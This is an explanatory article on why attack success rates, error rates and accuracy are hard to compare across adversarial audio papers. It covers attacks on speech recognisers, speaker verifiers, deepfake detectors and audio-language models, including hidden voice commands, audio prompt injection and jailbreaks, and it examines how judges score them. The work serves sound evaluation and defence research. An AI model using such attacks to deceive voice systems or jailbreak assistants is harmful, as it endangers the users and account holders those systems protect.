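# Why attack success rate, equal error rate and accuracy are hard to compare across adversarial audio papers, and what to report instead

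## The systems under attack and the numbers papers report

Adversarial audio is sound that someone has altered or synthesised to make a machine mishandle it. The machine may be transcribing speech, checking a caller's identity, screening for fakes or holding a conversation. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) traces such attacks back to the 1990s, when researchers got past early voice-login systems by playing them a recording of the rightful user. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) dates the first successful attack on a neural network for speech recognition to 2015, and on one for speaker recognition to 2018.

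Researchers usually summarize an attack in one or two percentages, which readers compare across papers. The comparison is sound only if the percentages measure the same thing, and that depends first on what the attacked system does.

### Four kinds of target

A speech recogniser turns speech into text. An attack on it succeeds if the transcript is wrong or, in a harder version, if the transcript contains a phrase the attacker chose in advance. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists one early attack that turned voice commands into sounds people could not understand.

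Speaker verification checks whether a speaker is who they claim to be. A user enrols by giving a few recordings, from which the system computes a voiceprint, a list of numbers that characterises the voice. At each later attempt, the system computes how similar the new recording is to the voiceprint. The attacker usually wants the system to accept the wrong person, though some attacks aim to make it reject the right one. Speaker identification is the related task of determining which enrolled person is speaking. A closed-set identifier always names an enrolled person, even when the speaker is a stranger, while an open-set identifier can also label the speaker unknown. In identification, an attacker may want one particular name or any wrong one.

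A deepfake detector scores whether speech is bona fide (genuine human speech) or synthetic, converted from another voice, or replayed. The anti-spoofing literature calls it a countermeasure, because it usually runs alongside speaker verification. Kassis and Hengartner, in *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021), write the two decisions in a form that shows how they differ. With $V$ for the verifier and $D$ for the detector:

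$$V(x, U) = h_V\big(g_V(x),\, g_V(DB(U))\big), \qquad D(x) = h_D\big(g_D(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the incoming audio, $g$ extracts acoustic features from it, and $h$ returns accept or reject. The verifier also uses $DB(U)$, the stored voiceprint of the claimed user $U$. The detector doesn't use the claimed identity, so a fake can pass it without sounding like $U$. Kassis and Hengartner require their attacker to pass both systems and convince a human listener, who steps in when someone challenges the machine's decision. "Breaking voice authentication" can therefore mean passing one, two or three tests.

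An audio-language model takes sound as input and answers in text or speech. Attackers try to make it give an answer that its safety training should prevent (a jailbreak), or follow instructions hidden in the audio (prompt injection, the subject of *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026)). The model's output is free-form, so a person, a rule or a second model has to judge whether the attack worked. The four categories overlap a little. For example, Kamel and colleagues describe systems that use an audio-language model to verify a speaker's identity.

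### How attacks differ

An adversarial perturbation is a small disturbance $\delta$ that the attacker adds to a recording $x$, chosen so that the system makes a mistake while a listener notices little or nothing. The altered recording is $x' = x + \delta$, and the attacker keeps the size of $\delta$ below some limit, $\lVert\delta\rVert < \varepsilon$. In voice cloning, the attacker instead generates the whole recording.

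A targeted attack is meant to produce one chosen outcome, such as a particular transcript or a login as a particular person. An untargeted attack is meant to produce any error. The surveys disagree on how this distinction applies to speaker verification. Lan and colleagues call every attack on a verifier targeted because a verifier has only two possible outputs, whereas Kamel and colleagues count attacks that merely cause false acceptances or false rejections as untargeted.

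In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only what the model returns. Papers disagree on whether an attack is still black-box if the model returns scores. Kamel and colleagues reserve the term for attackers who see only an accept or reject decision, and call those who also see scores grey-box. Lan and colleagues call FakeBob, a well-known attack that uses scores, black-box, while Tan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies of Speaker Recognition Systems*, discuss it under grey-box attacks.

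Digital input means giving the system an audio file directly. In over-the-air playback, a loudspeaker plays the sound into a room and a microphone picks it up, with noise and echo added on the way. Of the 29 attack papers that Tan and colleagues tabulate, 19 tested digital input only.

### From scores to error rates

Verifiers and deepfake detectors both give an input $x$ a score $s(x)$ and accept it if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Every input then falls into one of four groups. Write $TP$ for the number of inputs the system rightly accepts, $FN$ for those it wrongly rejects, $TN$ for those it rightly rejects and $FP$ for those it wrongly accepts. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of inputs that should be rejected but are accepted, and the false rejection rate (FRR) is the share that should be accepted but are rejected:

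$$\text{FAR} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}, \qquad \text{FRR} = \frac{FN}{FN + TP}$$

Suppose a verifier faces 1,000 attempts by rightful users and 1,000 by impostors. It rejects 20 of the users' attempts and accepts 50 of the impostors'. The false acceptance rate is 50/1,000, or 5%, and the false rejection rate is 20/1,000, or 2%. The denominators are worth checking even in reference works. Tan and colleagues misprint the false acceptance formula with $FP + FN$ (false acceptances plus false rejections) as the denominator, which in this example would give 50/70, or 71%.

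Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors and also more rightful users, so one rate falls as the other rises. The equal error rate (EER) is their common value at the threshold $\tau^*$ where they meet:

$$\text{EER} = \text{FAR}(\tau^*) = \text{FRR}(\tau^*)$$

It compresses a whole range of possible settings into one figure, and the figure belongs to a threshold that the deployed system may not use. Accuracy, by contrast, is the share of all decisions that are right at whatever threshold the researchers chose:

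$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + TN + FP + FN}$$

In the example that is 1,930/2,000, or 96.5%. The area under the curve (AUC) dispenses with the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen input of one class scores higher than a randomly chosen input of the other, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(X_{\text{genuine}}) > s(X_{\text{impostor}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2} P\big(s(X_{\text{genuine}}) = s(X_{\text{impostor}})\big)$$

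A value of 0.5 is what random scores would give, and 1 means that the two classes separate perfectly.

Now let an attacker perturb the 1,000 impostor recordings so that 900 of them get in. The false acceptance rate goes from 5% to 90%. Accuracy drops only to 54%, because the system still handles the rightful users as well as before. A third paper might describe the same break-in as an attack success rate of 90%:

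$$\text{Attack success rate} = \frac{\text{attempts counted as successful}}{\text{all attempts counted}}$$

Researchers can define both the numerator and the denominator of that fraction in different ways. In deepfake detection, the name of an error also depends on which class they treat as positive. A fake that the detector accepts as real is a false positive if bona fide speech is the positive class, and a false negative if fakes are.

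Speech recognisers need a different yardstick, since a transcript can be partly right. The word error rate (WER) counts the words the recogniser inserted ($I$), deleted ($D$) and substituted ($S$), and divides by the number $N$ of words in the reference text:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{I + D + S}{N}$$

If someone says "open the front door" and the recogniser returns "open the door now", it has dropped one word and added another, so the word error rate is 2/4, or 50%. The rate can exceed 100%, because nothing limits the number of inserted words.

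### One abbreviation, two meanings

Many authors shorten attack success rate to "ASR", which is also the standard abbreviation for automatic speech recognition. It has the second meaning in *SoK*, an overview by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2021) subtitled "The Faults in our ASRs", and in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026). Kamel and colleagues use both senses in one list of exclusion criteria. They exclude studies that deal only with speech recognition ("ASR") and studies without quantitative measures, giving "ASR" as an example of such a measure. Confusing the two can reverse a result, because a high attack success rate is good for the attacker but high "ASR accuracy" under attack is not.

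### Which measures researchers use

The revised survey by Kamel and colleagues covers 86 studies from literature up to March 2026 and excludes work that deals only with speech recognition. One of its tables summarises 14 studies of attacks on speaker recognition. An earlier version also has a table of seven attacks on deepfake detectors, the verifiers behind them, or both. Tan and colleagues tabulate 29 attack papers and list the measures each one used, which makes their table more useful for a count. The tally below leaves out a few rare measures, and a paper that used two measures appears in two rows.

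| Measure | 14 attacks on speaker recognition (Kamel) | 7 attacks on detectors and verifiers (Kamel) | 29 attacks (Tan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 5 | 1 | 21 |
| Percentage with no named measure | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| False acceptance or false positive rate | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Equal error rate | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Error rate of unstated kind | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted detection cost | 0 | 0 | 2 |
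| Word error rate | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | – | – | 12 |
| PESQ, a speech quality score | – | – | 7 |
| No number | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Attack success rate is by far the most common metric in the largest count, and Lan and colleagues also give it for seven of the nine attacks they compare. The 21 papers in the last column are listed under three names for it, with 17 under "ASR", three under "SR" (success rate) and one under "PTR" (prediction target rate). For attacks on deepfake detectors, no metric is most common. Four of the seven come with a number, and these are a success rate, an accuracy, a rise in the equal error rate and an "error rate" above 85%. Kamel and colleagues liken that last result to random guessing, which would be wrong only half the time when choosing between bona fide and fake.

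Such tallies are rough, because surveys do not always take the same number from a paper. Tan and colleagues list FakeBob under accuracy, while Kamel and colleagues give its attack success rate. For VMask, an attack on speaker verification, Kamel and colleagues report the false acceptance rate rising from 3.9% to 88.2%, while Tan and colleagues list word error rate and signal-to-noise ratio. VMask's perturbed audio was meant to keep the transcript of the original, so word error rate presumably measures stealth here. The attacker therefore wants it low, whereas an untargeted attacker wants a speech recogniser's word error rate to be high.

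The datasets vary as much as the measures. Kamel and colleagues describe the datasets without linking them to individual attacks, so these counts also come from Tan and colleagues. Eleven of the 29 papers they cover used LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Seven used VoxCeleb (celebrity interviews from YouTube), six used VCTK (people with various accents reading aloud) and four used TIMIT, a small and clean studio corpus. Two used ASVspoof 2019, a challenge set built for spoofing detection. Some papers used more than one of these, but fewer than half used any one corpus. Tan and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the field had no benchmarks for adversarial attacks and defences. Kamel and colleagues did not rerun the attacks under a common protocol, and they warn that their figures come from different datasets, models and metrics.

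Surveys can report different figures even for a single attack. In 2018 Kreuk and colleagues published the first adversarial attack on a neural speaker verifier. Kamel and colleagues report that it cut the system's accuracy from 85.5% to 37.5%, while Lan and colleagues report a drop from 87.5% to 25.75%. Both surveys have the false positive rate rising from 4.88% to 94.63%. Tan and colleagues give the attack a success rate of 90%. For FakeBob, one survey gives a success rate of 90.5%, another up to 99%, and the third 100% for playback over the air. The surveyors may have taken their figures from different experiments or copied some incorrectly, and a reader who has only the percentages cannot tell which.

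## Attack success rate: what counts as a success, and out of what

An attack success rate depends on which outcomes researchers count as successes and which attempts or goals they include in the denominator. If they try for the same goal several times, the rate also depends on how they combine the tries into one result. Two papers can each report 90% after making all of these choices differently. The percentages in older attack papers describe systems that vendors have since updated or replaced, but anyone who quotes them still needs to know how the researchers computed them.

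### Which outcomes count

Under the strictest rule, a targeted attack on a speech recogniser succeeds only if the transcript equals the attacker's phrase. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this rule in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, where they hid commands such as "open the door" in songs. They counted an attempt as a failure if a single word was wrong, but ignored capitalisation. Yakura and Sakuma (2018) also required a perfect transcript in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*. They hid phrases in music and sent it to DeepSpeech, a neural speech recogniser, through a loudspeaker and over FM radio.

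Exact match is a sensible rule for voice commands, because an assistant may do nothing if it hears "open the store" instead of "open the door". But it doesn't show how close a failed attempt came. While developing their clips, Yakura and Sakuma found that the success rate stayed at zero until the whole phrase came through, so they also measured edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the transcript into the target phrase. Two of their clips each worked in nine of ten plays over the loudspeaker. The average edit distance was 0.2 for the clip hiding "open the door" and 0.6 for the one hiding "ok google". Since each clip failed once, the first missed by two characters and the second by six, which is most of "ok google".

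Word error rate also registers partial success, but it means nothing until the reader knows which text the researchers compared the transcript with. In an untargeted attack the reference is what the speaker really said, and the attacker wants a high rate. In a targeted attack the reference is the attacker's phrase, and the attacker wants a low one. Suppose someone says "play some quiet music" and the attacker wants "open the front door":

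| Transcript | Word error rate against the true text | Word error rate against the target text | Untargeted attack, any error counts | Targeted attack, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| play some quiet music | 0% | 100% | fails | fails |
| play some quite music | 25% | 100% | succeeds | fails |
| plague sum quite muse | 100% | 100% | succeeds | fails |
| open the front store | 100% | 25% | succeeds | fails |
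| open the front door | 100% | 0% | succeeds | succeeds |

A word error rate of 25% could mean that the attacker barely disturbed the recogniser ("play some quite music", scored against the true text) or almost took control of it ("open the front store", scored against the target text). A rate of 100% against the true text could mean that the recogniser output gibberish or exactly the attacker's target. An attacker can even want a high rate against the target text. Fang and colleagues asked volunteers to write down any speech they heard in the clips and compared the answers with the hidden commands, so a low rate would have meant that people could make out the command.

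Taken literally, the any-error rule also counts the recogniser's ordinary mistakes as successes for the attacker. QuartzNet, an open-source recogniser that Fang and colleagues tested, has a word error rate of 10.4% on the harder test portion of LibriSpeech. If each word had an independent 10.4% chance of being wrong, about two thirds of ten-word sentences would contain an error without any attack ($1 - 0.896^{10} \approx 0.67$). Real errors cluster in difficult recordings, so the true share is probably lower, but it will be well above zero. For untargeted attacks on speech recognisers, the rise in word error rate over clean speech is much more informative than the share of transcripts that contain a mistake.

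In speaker verification, the meaning of success depends on whose voice the attacker starts with. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) set out the combinations in *AS2T*. An attack that starts with a stranger's voice succeeds when the verifier falsely accepts it, while one that starts with the enrolled user's own voice succeeds when the verifier falsely rejects it, locking the user out. A 90% success rate for the first attack is barely comparable to a 90% success rate for the second, because raising the verifier's threshold makes the first harder and the second easier. Chen and colleagues list seven earlier papers that attacked verification, all of them by making a stranger's voice pass as the enrolled user's. A reader who knows those papers may therefore take "success" to mean a break-in when a newer paper means a lockout.

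### Which attempts go into the denominator

A system's ordinary mistakes can inflate the attack success rate for speaker identification too. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) define the rate as 100% minus the system's accuracy on attacked recordings in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*. They tested a closed-set identifier with ten enrolled speakers on 1,000 recordings. It named the right speaker for 99.8% of the clean recordings, so ordinary mistakes could add at most 0.2 percentage points to the rate.

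Counting every error under attack as a success is more misleading when a defence lowers the clean accuracy. One of the defences Chen and colleagues tested, quantization, rounds each sample of the waveform to a coarser grid to try to remove small perturbations. With quantization, the identifier was right on 86.8% of clean recordings, and also on 86.8% of recordings perturbed with the mildest version of the CW2 attack by an attacker who did not know about the defence. The definition gives an attack success rate of 13.2%, although the attack caused no net loss of accuracy. Under the FakeBob attack, accuracy was 91.3%, so the success rate of 8.7% is lower than the 13.2% error rate with no attack. Chen and colleagues print the clean accuracy beside these results, so readers of their table can see what happened, but readers of a survey that quotes only the success rate can't.

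Counting only the inputs that the system handled correctly before the attack avoids this. Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *SOUNDBREAK*, did so when they added noise to the soundtracks of videos and put questions about the videos to models that take in sound, pictures and text:

$$\text{Attack success rate} = \frac{\text{right answers that the attack turned wrong}}{\text{answers that were right on the clean input}}$$

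Their stated reason is that the model's baseline errors would otherwise inflate the figure. How much they would inflate it follows from a little algebra. Let $a$ be the accuracy on clean inputs and $f$ the share of right answers that flip. If no wrong answer happens to become right, then

$$1 - \text{accuracy under attack} = (1 - a) + a f$$

The first term on the right is the error rate before the attack, which counts toward the result even when $f$ is zero. VideoLLaMA2, the main model that Hussain and colleagues tested, answered 95.6% of the questions correctly on one benchmark, AVQA. Their strongest attack flipped 96.0% of those answers and left an accuracy of 3.9%, so the two definitions agree almost exactly (96.0% and 96.1%). On a second benchmark, about musical performances, clean accuracy was 80.7% and the same attack flipped only 13.8% of the right answers. The other definition, which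 counts every wrong answer, gives $0.193 + 0.807 \times 0.138$, or about 30%, and would give 19% for an attack that did nothing. The choice of denominator therefore matters most for weak attacks on systems that already make many errors.

Deepfake detectors often perform well on their developers' test data. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *SA*, attacked ten versions of two detectors that had classified 97.8% to 99.8% of clean test recordings correctly, so ordinary errors could add at most 2.2 percentage points to an attack success rate. But their headline figure, a 192% improvement in the attack success rate against one black-box detector, is ambiguous. It must be a relative gain, because a rate cannot rise by 192 percentage points, and it could mean a rise from 10% to 29% or from 30% to 88%.

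Researchers also change the denominator when they choose which attempts to test. Fang and colleagues built their clips using four recognisers of their own and kept only the clips that fooled all four, so the rest never counted as failures. This filtering reasonably models what an attacker would do, but a success rate computed after it covers a different population from one computed over all the clips generated.

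At the other extreme, some attempts can't fail. A closed-set identifier always names one of its enrolled speakers, so a stranger who wants to be identified as any of them succeeds without altering the audio. In *AS2T*, Chen and colleagues exclude this case for that reason. Including it would raise a study's success rate without making the attack any better.

### Several tries at one goal

Suppose an attacker has ten commands and makes 20 clips for each, 200 clips in all. For the ten commands, the number of clips that work is 20, 12, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 1, 1 and 0, which adds up to 60. The researcher who writes this up could report any of the following:

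| What the researcher counts | Result | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clips that work | 60 of 200 | 30% |
| Commands for which at least one clip works | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Commands for which more than half of the clips work | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Commands for which at least one of five randomly picked clips works | 6.4 of 10 on average | 64% |

All four rates are correct, but a reader can't work out one from another. If a rival attack also had 60 working clips, but they were all 20 clips for three commands and none for the other seven, every row would be 30%. The two attacks would tie when counted by clips, but one would look three times as good as the other when counted by commands.

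Fang and colleagues tested their attack over the air against Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa. They made ten clips for each of ten commands, played each clip up to three times, and counted a command as a success if at least one clip worked. This gave the 100% success rate reported in the abstract. On average, 6.6 of the ten clips for a command were effective, which is 66% by clip. The rate per play could be lower again. If a clip counted as effective when any of its three plays worked, and every play had the same independent chance of working, that chance would be about 30%, since $1 - 0.7^3 \approx 0.66$. So 100%, 66% and 30% might all describe the same experiment. Fang and colleagues also compared their attack with two earlier ones by command, reporting 100% for theirs and 80% and 45% for the others. The gaps could be different by clip or by play.

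Yakura and Sakuma counted individual plays of clips they had already chosen for their success. For each of six combinations of music and phrase, they produced 500 intermediate versions of the clip and played every version ten times, which took more than 18 hours per combination. They then picked out versions that had worked every time through both the loudspeaker and the radio. They found such a version for all six combinations, and this is the "success rate of 100%" that they report. It therefore describes the best of many versions, not a typical one. They also list versions with a weaker perturbation that worked at least half the time, with success rates from 50% to 100%.

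### What a rate is an estimate of

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain when attack success rates can be compared. They write about jailbreaks of text models, but the core of their argument does not depend on text. They argue that calling one attack better than another is a claim about the probability that each achieves a goal drawn from some population of goals, not only about the prompts in the experiment. That probability depends on stated conditions and a stated definition of success, and the published rate is an estimate of it. Comparing two rates therefore makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and if the rates measure those probabilities properly, which they call measurement validity. Measurement validity fails if, for instance, the judge makes more mistakes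 on one model's answers than on another's.

Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. No one would accept that comparison, however many patients took part. More data makes each estimate more precise, but the two are still estimates of different things, so confidence intervals don't solve the problem.

They point out that the name "attack success rate" is itself misleading, because most such rates give the share of goals achieved and not the share of attacks that work. For a goal $g$ drawn from a population $\mathcal{D}$, let $s_k(g)$ be 1 if the $k$-th try succeeds and 0 if it fails. Two quantities that papers report under the same name are

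$$\alpha_{1} = P_{g \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(s_1(g) = 1\big), \qquad \alpha_{K} = P_{g \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big(\max_{k \le K} s_k(g) = 1\Big)$$

The first is the chance that a single try succeeds. The second is the chance that at least one of $K$ tries does. If every try at a given goal has the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success at that goal is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

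This grows very quickly. With $p$ at 1%, it is 39% after 50 tries and 98% after 392.

The number 392 comes from a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues. They proposed a jailbreak that leaves the prompt alone and varies the settings by which the model picks its next word. On a version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight language model, their method scored 0.89, while GCG, an established attack that appends an optimised string of characters to the prompt, scored 0.31. But GCG got one response per prompt, while the new method got eight responses at each of 49 settings, 392 in total, from which a scoring model selected the most promising one for the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that we can't tell from these two scores which attack is more effective. They suggest that a fairer test would have credited GCG with a success if any of 392 strings from its 500 optimisation steps had worked.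 They don't claim that GCG would have won that test.

They ran an experiment to see where the high score came from. They collected 49 responses to each of the same 100 prompts at each of the 49 settings, on two sizes of Llama 2. The success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 at almost all settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose with the temperature, which controls how random the output is. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed on a single try, while others went from practically no chance to a small one, and over 49 tries a small chance is enough. Two prompts with chances of 0.4 and 0 average 0.2, and so do two prompts with chances of 0.2 each. After 49 tries per prompt, the first pair will almost certainly yield one successful prompt and the second pair two. The two imaginary attacks with 60 working clips differ in the same way.

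An attack scored as best of $K$ needs a baseline scored as best of $K$. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this with 160 prompts from a comparison of 17 jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues. For one Llama 2 model, that comparison had reported a baseline of 0.31, using one response to each unaltered prompt, and 0.88 for the best jailbreak, using about 50 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues instead collected 50 responses to each unaltered prompt at a high temperature, and at least one response succeeded for 0.83 of the prompts. The two studies used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 cannot be used to rank the methods. Repetition also multiplies a judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of failed responses would produce a success rate of 39% over 50 tries even if every response failed. Even so, most of the apparent gain from 0.31 to 0.88 may come from repetition.

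Audio papers can make the same mistake. If a verifier accepts 5% of ordinary impostor attempts at its usual threshold, an impostor who tries ten times without any attack would be accepted at least once 40% of the time if the tries were independent. The tries aren't quite independent because they all come from the same voice, so the true rate is probably lower. A best-of-ten attack success rate should be compared with this ten-try rate without an attack, not with the 5%.

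Even labels that look precise can be ambiguous. Chouldechova and colleagues found "Top-1" used for two different calculations. Some researchers count a goal as achieved if any variant of the attack works for it, even if a different variant works for each goal. Others compute each variant's success rate across all goals and report the highest. Suppose the 20 clips for each of the ten commands used the same 20 songs, and the best song worked for five commands. The first calculation gives 90%, because at least one song worked for nine of the commands, and the second gives 50%. Fang and colleagues let a different clip succeed for each command. Hussain and colleagues trained a single ten-second perturbation for each attack and added it to every soundtrack, which is much harder to make work. Their 96% and the 100% of Fang and colleagues therefore measure different things, even apart from the difference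 between the systems.

The population of goals must also match. Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing success rates across different categories of harmful request is like giving one group a novice's test and another a graduate's. Hidden phrases vary in difficulty too. In both pieces of music that Yakura and Sakuma used, making "ok google" succeed every time took a far stronger perturbation than doing the same for "hello world". They tested three phrases, while Fang and colleagues tested one set of 10 commands and another of 20. Researchers choose these lists by hand, so two papers' rates may differ because their lists do.

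Readers often can't check how a paper calculated its attack success rate. In their literature review, Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of the rate were often ambiguous and that the published code often omitted the calculation. Converting one kind of rate into another is also usually impossible unless the researchers kept a record of each attempt.

### When best-of-many is the right rate

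A best-of-many rate is still the right one when a real attacker can retry freely and needs to succeed only once. Someone who has hidden a loudspeaker near a voice assistant in an empty house can play all 20 clips for a command, because the assistant won't lock after repeated failures. For that attacker, 90% is the right figure, and using 30% would understate the danger. Yakura and Sakuma similarly consider their clips that worked half the time a major threat if the attacker can tolerate failures. Such a clip has an 87.5% chance of working at least once in three plays, if the plays are independent.

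The value of $K$ should then be the number of tries the attacker would really have. A telephone bank that blocks the account after three failed voice checks allows three. If the first failure alerts a human agent, the single-try rate is the relevant one, and a best-of-20 figure describes an attack nobody could carry out. The right $K$ can differ even for the same jailbreak. A user jailbreaking a chatbot on their own account sees every response and can keep asking until one is useful. Someone who has planted instructions in a recording that another person will play may get only one response, and may never see it.

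An attacker who owns the same model of device as the victim may also be able to rehearse, trying all 20 clips at home and then playing the victim only the one that worked. Best-of-many is the right way to choose that clip, but success at home doesn't show how reliably it will work in a different room. The relevant success rate is how often the chosen clip works in new plays that weren't used to choose it.

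## Success decided by a judge: audio-language models

An audio-language model's free-form answers are harder to score than a transcript or a verifier's decision. Given a harmful spoken request, the model might refuse, change the subject, misunderstand, write a parody or supply what the speaker wanted, and it can do more than one of these in a single reply. A judge has to sort the replies into successes and failures before anyone can calculate an attack success rate. Two papers can report different rates for the same model and recordings because their judges differ.

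The most detailed evidence on judges comes from text-only language models. The kinds of error it documents can also occur with audio-language models, but the figures are for text models only.

### What each kind of judge checks

Refusal-word matching, also called keyword matching, searches the response for phrases such as "Sorry, I can't" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. *Audio Jailbreak* (2025), a benchmark for audio-language models, computes its attack success rate this way. A safety classifier is a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, often using a fixed list of harm categories. A model judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the request, the response and written instructions, and returns a verdict or a score. Human raters follow a written guideline or use their own sense of what is harmful.

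Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, point out that "success" can mean two things: that the model did what the request asked, or that its output could cause harm. Keyword matching tests neither. Suppose a speaker asks for a fake news story about an election:

| Response | No refusal phrase? | Unsafe text? | Does what was asked? | Could plausibly mislead? |
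|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, I can't help with that" | no | no | no | no |
| The same refusal in Italian | yes, if the list is in English | no | no | no |
| Tips on spotting fake shoes, after mishearing "news" | yes | no | no | no |
| An obviously absurd parody | yes | depends on the categories | arguably | no |
| A believable false story that opens "We are sorry to report" | no, if the list includes "sorry" | yes, if misinformation is a category | yes | yes |

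Keyword matching can therefore err in both directions, so a keyword-based success rate is not even a reliable upper bound. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026), a study of text models, reports a case in which keyword matching gave a success rate of 38.65% and a model judge gave 72.69% for the same 520 prompts. For another attack on another model, keyword matching gave 82.69% and the judge 18.08%. Keyword matching undercounted successes when harmful answers happened to contain a listed refusal phrase. It overcounted them when models refused in other languages or repeated the same few words hundreds of times.

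A reply can also decline a request and then supply the harmful content anyway. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), also on text models, handles this by using separate labels for refusal and useful harmful content. A judge that assigns only one label needs a rule for such replies, and papers may use different rules.

Judges that give scores also need a cut-off. In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 audio-language models. They had GPT-4o rate each text response from 1 (safest) to 5 and counted 4 or more as a success. A 4 means the response contains clearly prohibited content but doesn't directly fulfil the request, so their success rate includes some replies that would fail a test of whether the model did what was asked. Wan and colleagues compared cut-offs on text models. For one set of 1–5 scores, the attack success rate was 4.6% when they counted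 scores of 3 and above as successes, and 1.3% when they counted only 5s.

### How judge errors change the measured rate

Even with a settled definition of success, a judge will apply it imperfectly. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it counts as successes. Out of all responses, a fraction $\alpha$ are real successes, and the judge passes TPR of them. The remaining $1-\alpha$ are failures, and the judge passes FPR of those. Adding the two groups gives the expected measured rate:

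$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In their example, the true rate is 0.5 for both systems and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, yet the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. Those numbers imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on system A, and 0.90 and 0.30 on system B:

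$$\text{A: } 0.76 \times 0.5 + 0.16 \times 0.5 = 0.46, \qquad \text{B: } 0.90 \times 0.5 + 0.30 \times 0.5 = 0.60$$

The judge is too strict with A and too lenient with B, and its overall accuracy does not show this. The distortion is worse when attacks rarely work. If the true attack success rate were 2% and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the measured rates would be 17% for A and 31% for B, and nearly all of the counted successes would be false positives.

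If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on both systems, and the TPR is the larger of the two, the measured rates at least come out in the right order. The gap between them shrinks by a factor of TPR − FPR, so with system A's error rates, a true difference of 20 percentage points would look like 12. A researcher who knows both error rates can also undo the distortion:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

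All of this assumes one response per goal. With many tries, false positives pile up, as the discussion of best-of-many counting showed.

Judges make different errors on different systems. *Sparse Tokens Suffice* (2026), a study of audio-language models, reports that its usual judge produced many false positives on LLaMA-Omni. For instance, the judge counted a reply as compliance when the reply said only that the harmful task was possible with machine learning. The researchers switched to Gemini 3 Flash as the judge for that model. This probably made the LLaMA-Omni figure more accurate, but comparisons with the study's other models now involve two judges.

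A judge's errors can also depend on the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a judge that counted responses consisting only of an end-of-text marker as successful attacks. They suggest that attacks which confuse a model into rambling may produce more false positives than attacks written in ordinary language. The risk is greater when the attacker optimises against the judge. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4o to guide their strongest attack, AdvWave, through 30 rounds of revision, and used the same model and scoring instructions to decide whether it had succeeded. This process can find responses that the judge wrongly counts as successes, as well as real successes, so the published 96.2% success rate may be somewhat too high.

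Peng and colleagues did check their judge against people on 180 responses and found close agreement, with a false positive rate (FPR) of 1.7%, which matches 3 errors in 180. If they divided by all 180 responses rather than only the failures among them, the correct FPR for the formula is higher.

### The same responses under different judges

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers that tested text models by attacking them. Sixty-six reported an attack success rate, but only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge. To judge success, 39 papers used classifiers, 35 used model judges, 14 used refusal-word matching and 13 used human raters, with some papers using several of these methods.

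They then ran eight judges from this literature on the same 1,040 responses: refusal-word matching, three classifiers, and GPT-4o with four different sets of instructions. The responses came from two text models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, each given the same 520 harmful requests under the GCG attack. One of the researchers labelled every response by hand and found success rates of 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. The judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and both extremes were for the same 520 Llama-3 responses.

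The published error counts for four of the judges give their TPR and FPR relative to the human labels, with the two models pooled:

| Judge | Successes missed (of 48) | Failures passed (of 992) | TPR | FPR | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | – | – | 4.6% |
| Refusal-word matching | 7 | 27 | 85% | 2.7% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 94% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 56% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
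| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 27% | 4.5% | 5.6% |

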